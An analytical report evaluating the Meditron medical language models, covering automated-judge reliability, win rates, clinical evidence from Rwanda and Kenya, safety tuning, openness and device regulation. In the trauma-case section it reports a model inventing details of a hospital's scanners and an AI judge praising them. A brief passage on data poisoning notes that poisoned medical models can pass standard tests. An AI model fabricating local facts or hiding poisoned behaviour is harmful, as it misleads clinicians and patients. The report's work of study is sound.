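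The preprint calls the judge "statistically indistinguishable from a typical human rater" because its kappa lies within two standard deviations of the human mean. That test is too easy to pass. The standard deviation was 0.228, so the accepted range is −0.14 to 0.78, which includes zero, the kappa expected from random choices. The human figures vary this much partly because some raters judged only ten or so comparisons. The 95% confidence intervals are more informative, and they do not overlap, at 0.21 to 0.25 for the judge and 0.29 to 0.35 for the human mean.

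The automated judge, Auto-MOOVE, is weakest on safety. Clinicians scored the answers they preferred 0.76 points higher on harmlessness and 0.48 points higher on fairness than the ones they rejected. For the judge, the difference was 0.03 on both. The judge also separated answers less sharply than clinicians on the other seven criteria, but the difference nearly disappeared only on these two. The team accepts that Auto-MOOVE is unsuitable for deciding whether a model is harmless or fair enough to deploy.

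The clinicians' average gap of 0.76 is compatible with the finding by Elhassan and colleagues that preference is a poor guide to safety. Even with that gap, the preferred answer could have been no safer in many individual votes, and the resulting ranking of models could be misleading. An automated judge that imitated clinicians' preferences perfectly would have the same weakness.

### Win rates depend on the judge

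The project page reports that every MeditronFO model is preferred to its base model, with win rates from 67.2% to 92%. Those figures come from one judge, Qwen3-235B, and the preprint's appendix gives results for other judges. A dash in the table below means that the appendix has no figure.

| Comparison | Qwen3-30B (%) | Qwen3-235B (%) | GPT-OSS-120B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B-MeditronFO over Apertus-70B | 79.6 | 87.7 | 76.1 |
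| OLMo-2-32B-MeditronFO over OLMo-2-32B | 83.7 | 84.8 | 67.5 |
| EuroLLM-22B-MeditronFO over EuroLLM-22B | 54.0 | 67.2 | 43.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B-MeditronFO over Gemma-3-27B | 64.9 | – | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B-MeditronFO over MedGemma-27B | 66.3 | 58.6 | – |

With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, EuroLLM-22B did better without medical training. This exception appears in the preprint's main text but not in its abstract or on the project page. The Gemma version's lead over MedGemma is 58.6% or 66.3%, depending on which Qwen model is the judge.

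The result for Apertus-70B is much firmer. Eight judges from six model families all preferred the MeditronFO version, with win rates from 73.2% (judged by Llama-3.3-70B) to 93.7% (judged by Nemotron-3-Nano-30B). EPFLiGHT has since reported 89.7% for this model. For Apertus-8B, the later figure is 74.2% on 516 cases written by clinicians, compared with 87.8% in May, when Qwen3-30B was the judge.

MeditronFO's training data include synthetic cases modelled on MOOVE's, which might have given it an unfair advantage. When the team removed these cases, Apertus-70B's win rate with Qwen3-30B as judge fell only from 79.6% to 75.5%, so training on similar cases explains little of the lead.

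A judge might also favour answers in its own style. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the training answers for Apertus-70B-MeditronFO, yet it gave that model the second-lowest win rate of the eight judges. The version trained on Qwen 3 30B's answers lost to the original Apertus, with a win rate of 41.7%, even though the judge was a Qwen model of the same size. Simple self-preference is therefore an unlikely explanation. Language models may still share a bias towards certain kinds of answer, such as long or detailed ones, and adding more of them as judges would not reveal it.

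### A trauma case

The preprint reproduces two cases in which a judge preferred Gemma-3-27B-MeditronFO to MedGemma. In the first, an emergency radiologist at CHUV asks about an 18-year-old man after a severe bicycle accident. The patient is fully conscious but has unstable circulation and severe upper abdominal pain. The radiologist asks which scan to do, what settings to use, and what the most likely diagnosis is.

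Both models recommended computed tomography (CT) with an injected contrast agent. MedGemma proposed scanning the head, neck, chest, abdomen and pelvis, and named bleeding from the spleen or liver as the likely cause. The MeditronFO model proposed scanning the abdomen and pelvis, and gave the protocol in a long table. It also described equipment at CHUV, including dual-energy CT, although the prompt only named the hospital and gave no information about its scanners. The answer combined a Siemens dose-control feature with image software from Philips, a competitor.

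The judge credited the MeditronFO answer with "superior contextual awareness" for these details and rated it slightly better, although it had no information to check them against. A clinician at CHUV would know at once whether the details were right, but a doctor elsewhere might mistake invented ones for local knowledge.

*Major trauma* (2016), a guideline from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), advises doctors to consider immediate CT for suspected bleeding if the patient is responding to resuscitation or has stable circulation. If an unstable patient is not responding to fluids, it advises limiting imaging to the minimum needed to direct treatment, such as a quick ultrasound scan or X-rays of the chest and pelvis. The right choice therefore depends on how this patient responded to fluids, which the radiologist had not mentioned. Neither model's answer included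 a question about this or gave different advice for each case. MedGemma's answer also called CT the "gold standard" for unstable patients.

The MeditronFO answer included bedside ultrasound as the first step, which MedGemma's answer left out, although it then recommended CT anyway. The judge's verdict does not mention this advantage. MedGemma's choice of scan area was closer to the NICE guideline, which recommends whole-body CT for adults with blunt major trauma and suspected multiple injuries. The MeditronFO answer also recommended a second injection of contrast agent, bringing the total for a 70-kilogram patient to between 161 and 210 millilitres, compared with 100 to 150 in MedGemma's answer. The judge nevertheless described both answers as harmless and well aligned with guidelines.

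The second case, about blood markers after a child's brain injury, raises doubts about how accurately the judge reads the answers. Its verdict criticises MedGemma for omitting the marker neurofilament light chain, but also lists it among the markers MedGemma correctly identified. It also marks MedGemma down for stopping mid-sentence, but in the printed versions the answer that breaks off is MeditronFO's.

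## Safety and readiness for use, above all where resources are scarce

People who call a medical model "ready for clinical use" may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence:

- The model knows medicine. Exams can test this.
- Its answers are safe. Clinicians have to read the answers and look for possible harm.
- Clinicians make better decisions with it. Researchers have to compare clinicians who have the model with clinicians who don't.
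- Patients fare better. Researchers have to follow patients afterwards, preferably in a randomised trial, where chance decides which clinicians get the model.

A model that passes exams can still give dangerous advice, and doctors can ignore its advice when it is good. Even when a model improves doctors' decisions, this may make little difference to patients who would have recovered anyway.

The evidence on Meditron concerns its medical knowledge and, to a lesser extent, the safety of its written answers. Its exam scores show that it knows a good deal of medicine, but the ratings of its answers are less reassuring. The 2024 physician panel thought that 9% of Meditron-70B's answers could cause severe harm. For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical Large Language Models in Intensive Care Medicine* (2026), Klug, Burger and colleagues, including Hartley, asked eight specialists at a Swiss university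 hospital to write 200 questions and rate the answers of the 70-billion-parameter Meditron-3. The answers averaged 4.10 out of 5 for clear communication, but the team concluded that in intensive care the model falls short on following guidelines (3.33) and on relevance and completeness (3.06).

*Ensuring Safety and Trust* (2024) reports that Meditron-70B was no safer than Llama 3 8B, a much smaller general model, on multiple-choice safety questions. Prompting the models in that study to behave safely made no noticeable difference.

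Harder cases don't seem to make models more cautious either. Across all the models on MOOVE, Elhassan and colleagues found harmlessness failures in 22% of ratings for short cases and 37% for long ones, yet the models referred the patient to someone else in only about 1% of both. (These failure rates are higher than any single model's overall rate in the same paper, so the increase is more informative than the levels.)

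### What the developers advise

In a safety advisory in their 2023 paper, Hernández Cano and colleagues recommended against deploying Meditron in medicine without adapting it to the particular use and testing it further, "specifically including randomized controlled trials in real-world practice settings". EPFLiGHT describes Meditron-3 as a research-only model that has not been validated for medical use, and warns patients not to diagnose themselves with it.

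For MeditronFO, the team recommends a safety evaluation in the relevant field before any "deployment-adjacent use". This is weaker than the 2023 condition, because a safety evaluation need not involve patients. The Apache licence on the fully open models does not require users to follow the recommendation.

### Trials and planned deployments

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published trial of Meditron with patients and no public record of a clinic using it routinely. The ICRC was a research partner in 2023, but there seems to be no record of it deploying Meditron in the field.

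Lausanne's university hospital, CHUV, has gone furthest in adapting the model to one institution, but its clinicians rated answers to written cases and did not use the model to treat patients. In slides about the project, Carra (2026) gives the hospital's reasons for wanting its own model, including patient privacy, integration with electronic health records and independence from a single supplier.

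The most concrete African plan is MAM\*AI, a project to give midwives in Zanzibar a version of Meditron for maternal care. EPFL's partners are the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute and D-tree, a non-profit that works on health care in Africa. Swissinfo's undated article *Can AI bridge the access to healthcare gap in sub-Saharan Africa?* reports that the app had not yet launched, talks with the health authorities were nearly complete and the team was looking for more money. It is unclear whether the midwives have since received the app. The article also mentions "extensive clinical trials" of Meditron, but it describes doctors asking questions and rating the answers, which does not test the effect on patients.

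Maternal care may be a sensible first clinical use. In the MOOVE data, clinicians failed 3.6% of 2,084 answers about reproductive health on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 38.2% of answers in pathology. However, these answers came from many models, and the reproductive health cases may have been easier.

The trials described in EPFL's June 2026 announcement of MeditronFO were still in preparation, although the heading above them read "Real-world testing begins". The project, called MED.USE, will run for several years at sites from Switzerland to Tanzania. The researchers want to know whether clinicians follow or reject a model's recommendations, how this affects patients, and whether AI can reduce unnecessary treatment. Existing studies of Meditron don't answer these questions.

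### Why clinics with few doctors might want it

Swissinfo cites a World Health Organization estimate that the world will be short of 11 million health workers by 2030. In many places, people first turn to a community health worker, often a volunteer with a few months' training. A model could remind these workers what to check. For example, if a pregnant woman has a headache, it could suggest measuring her blood pressure, because she might have pre-eclampsia, which can kill her and her baby if nobody recognises it.

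A clinic can run an open-weight model without an internet connection, keep patients' records on the premises and continue using the model if a supplier changes its prices or closes. Meditron's training text includes WHO and ICRC guidelines, which cover places without specialists or advanced equipment. *Expanding the Meditron Protocol* (Boisson, 2025) lists 7,504 guideline texts from these two organisations in the training mixture for the later small models.

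Scarcity also makes errors more dangerous. Agata Ferretti, a bioethicist, told Swissinfo that people who rely on health apps in developing countries often have no alternative. A health worker in a remote village may have no colleague who can check a doubtful answer.

### A test with Rwandan health workers' questions

The most direct evidence on Meditron in such a setting comes from *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, by Samuel Rutunda and colleagues. 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts recorded questions based on typical patients. Local general practitioners, senior nurses and five language models answered them. Senior doctors then rated a random sample of the answers on 11 criteria, such as accuracy, possible harm and understanding of the local context.

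For questions in English, the models' average scores out of 5 were:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o | 4.53 |
| o3-mini | 4.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.16 |
| Meditron-70B | 3.99 |

Meditron came last among the models but scored higher than the local clinicians. Judging by Gemini's reported lead over them, the general practitioners averaged about 3.7. Some of the models' advantage may come from the length of their answers, because the clinicians wrote briefly and lost marks for leaving things out.

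The questions were also better than those a model would receive in daily use. The researchers trained the health workers to include the patient's age, history and symptoms, and nurses then rejected about a fifth of the 7,143 questions for reasons such as missing information or inaudible recordings.

The health workers had recorded their questions in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language. When the researchers gave Meditron 105 questions in that language, its answers were unusable, so they dropped it from that part of the study. The other four models' scores fell by only 0.15 points on average.

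### Language, hardware and local practice

Meditron-70B's failure in Kinyarwanda is unsurprising, since its base model had learned mostly from English and Hernández Cano and colleagues removed non-English guidelines and papers from their corpus. A translation program could help, but only if it translated well. In the Rwandan study, linguists left unchanged only 586 of a local program's 2,784 translations, but nearly all of GPT-4o's. A clinic that relied on GPT-4o for translation would need an internet connection, and could then ask GPT-4o the medical question directly.

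Running the large model locally is also expensive. At two bytes per parameter, its 70 billion parameters need 140 gigabytes of memory, and the Rwandan team rented two A100 data-centre processors to run Meditron. Commercial models cost about a third of a cent per answer. A clinic with a reliable internet connection would therefore struggle to save money by hosting Meditron-70B itself, and would need another reason to do so, such as privacy or control.

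An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory and can run on a good desktop computer. The benefit of medical training varies among models this small. In *Fully Open Meditron*, the two smallest models gained the most, although part of their gain is probably an artefact of one test. Meditron-3 8B gained nothing on the five medical exams that Boisson used, averaging 65.8% against 66.2% for the general Llama 3.1 8B. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 1.8 points from medical training, but its score for following instructions fell from 64.8 to 49.5.

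Good advice also depends on where the patient is. A child with a high fever needs a different assessment where malaria is common, and the available drugs and recommended doses vary between countries. The 2024 panel found that Meditron-70B often answered without prompting the user for the location. An app could supply the country and the local protocol automatically, but someone would still have to test whether the model uses them correctly.

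People who create training data can unknowingly bias it towards rich countries. The prompts for MeditronFO's synthetic questions originally restricted "controversial" and "outdated" content. The four physicians who reviewed the prompts had this restriction changed because it could have excluded treatments that remain standard care in poorer settings. They also asked for explicit geographic context and less US-centred wording. An engineer without clinical experience in those settings could easily have missed the problem.

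AfriMed-QA, a large collection of English-language questions on African medicine, addresses part of the same bias. Rutunda and colleagues note that models perform differently on its questions than on US exam questions, probably in part because diseases, symptoms and health facilities differ. The MeditronFO team added AfriMed-QA to the training data, but its main results come from five other tests, so they cannot show whether the addition helped. An English-language exam also cannot show whether a model can advise a health worker who speaks Kinyarwanda.

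### What happened when clinics used other models

Clinics in Kenya have tested other language models with real patients. In 2025, Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, studied AI Consult, a tool built on an OpenAI model that checks a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups.

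A randomised trial with results published in June 2026 examined outcomes more closely. It ran in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities between April and July 2025. The researchers assigned 52 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but are not doctors, to work with an AI tool in the electronic record, and 51 to work without it. They analysed 9,702 patient visits.

According to ReachMD's *Generative AI Decision Support in Kenyan Primary Care Trial* (2026), clinicians with the AI tool wrote better diagnostic notes and treatment plans, but 14-day treatment failure rates did not differ significantly. Antibiotic spending was lower, although this finding was exploratory. ReachMD's *AI Clinical Support Tool Improved Primary Care Decisions* (2026) adds that hospital admissions, deaths and patient satisfaction were similar, and that the investigators found no evidence of harm.

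The tool may have had a benefit even though the difference was not significant. If 4% of patients normally have a treatment failure and a tool prevents one in eight of those failures, a trial would need roughly 23,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need even more because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. MED.USE may have the same problem if it measures effects on patients in ordinary primary care.

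Members of the public may benefit less than clinicians. In a study led by the University of Oxford, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who could use any source they liked. Users often left out important details and did not always accept a correct suggestion.

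These studies support testing Meditron in clinics, but they don't show that it would work there. The Kenyan tools used other models, ran inside an electronic record and left the decision to a trained clinician. In Rwanda, Meditron-70B scored about half a point below GPT-4o, so it might produce fewer useful warnings or more false ones. Newer Meditron models could do better, but no one has published a comparable test of them. The Oxford result also suggests that a model that answers carefully written questions well may do worse in real conversations with community health workers, who have more training than the public but less than clinical officers.

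### Training Meditron to refuse unsafe requests

Boisson, then a master's student at EPFL, tried to make several small Meditron models safer with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. For about 2,400 risky prompts, Boisson used GPT-4o's reply as the better answer and Meditron-3 8B's as the worse one.

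Another language model then judged how each version handled 532 requests that a model should refuse or identify as unsafe. The table gives scores before and after safety tuning. Meditron-3.5 8B is Meditron-3 8B with extra training in conversation.

| Model | Unsafe requests handled well (%) | Following instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-3.5 8B | 72.9 / 83.5 | 36.5 / 29.2 |
| Medicouenne-3B, built on Qwen 2.5 | 81.4 / 86.7 | 49.5 / 43.2 |
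| Mephitron-14B, built on Phi-4 | 81.8 / 75.9 | 14.0 / 14.1 |

The tuning helped the first two models but made them worse at following instructions, and Mephitron became less safe. Exam scores barely changed. Meditron-3 had scored 78.6% before the conversation training, so part of Meditron-3.5's improvement only made up for a later drop.

The evidence is mixed on Boisson's claim that medical training weakens safety. Meditron-3 8B scored 52.7 on an ethics test, well below Llama 3.1 8B's 66.8. But a small Gemma model responded well to more of the unsafe requests after medical training than before it. There is no figure for Llama 3.1 on the unsafe-request test.

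Only 14 of the 532 requests concern medicine. The rest cover topics such as hate speech and malicious instructions, so a high score is little evidence that a model would recommend the right dose. Technical problems prevented Boisson from finishing fine-tuning the 70B model, and the thesis reports no safety-tuned version of it.

### Does openness make the models safer?

Public training data allow outside audits, but *Fully Open Meditron* acknowledges that others can reuse the recipe without equivalent checks. Open weights already let people use or alter Meditron without supervision. The published recipe also makes it cheap to produce a new medical model from a different base, and nothing requires the maker to involve a doctor.

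Data poisoning, in which someone plants false information in a model's training data, strengthens the case for inspecting that data. A 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* by Daniel Alber and colleagues showed that a poisoned medical model can still do well on standard tests, so a hospital can't rule out poisoning from exam scores. If the training data is public, investigators can at least search it for the source of a dangerous answer.

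Physicians have checked only a tiny sample of MeditronFO's synthetic examples, so someone still has to check the rest. Publishing the corpus also lets attackers alter it and pass it on under a similar name, so users need to verify that they have the original. On balance, openness probably helps an organisation with the staff to audit a model and test it locally, but a small clinic would depend on somebody else to do this.

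### When the law treats a model as a medical device

Under EU law, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease in individual patients. Swiss law uses essentially the same test. The intended purpose depends on what the manufacturer writes in materials such as the instructions and promotional material.

EU and Swiss medical device laws would normally not cover a model that EPFL offers only for research. A company that sold a Meditron app to help doctors choose treatments would normally need to demonstrate the app's safety and performance, usually to an independent certification body. Hospitals that build software for their own patients can qualify for lighter requirements, which could apply to CHUV. These laws do not apply to a clinic in Zanzibar, where the local authorities would have to decide what evidence to require.
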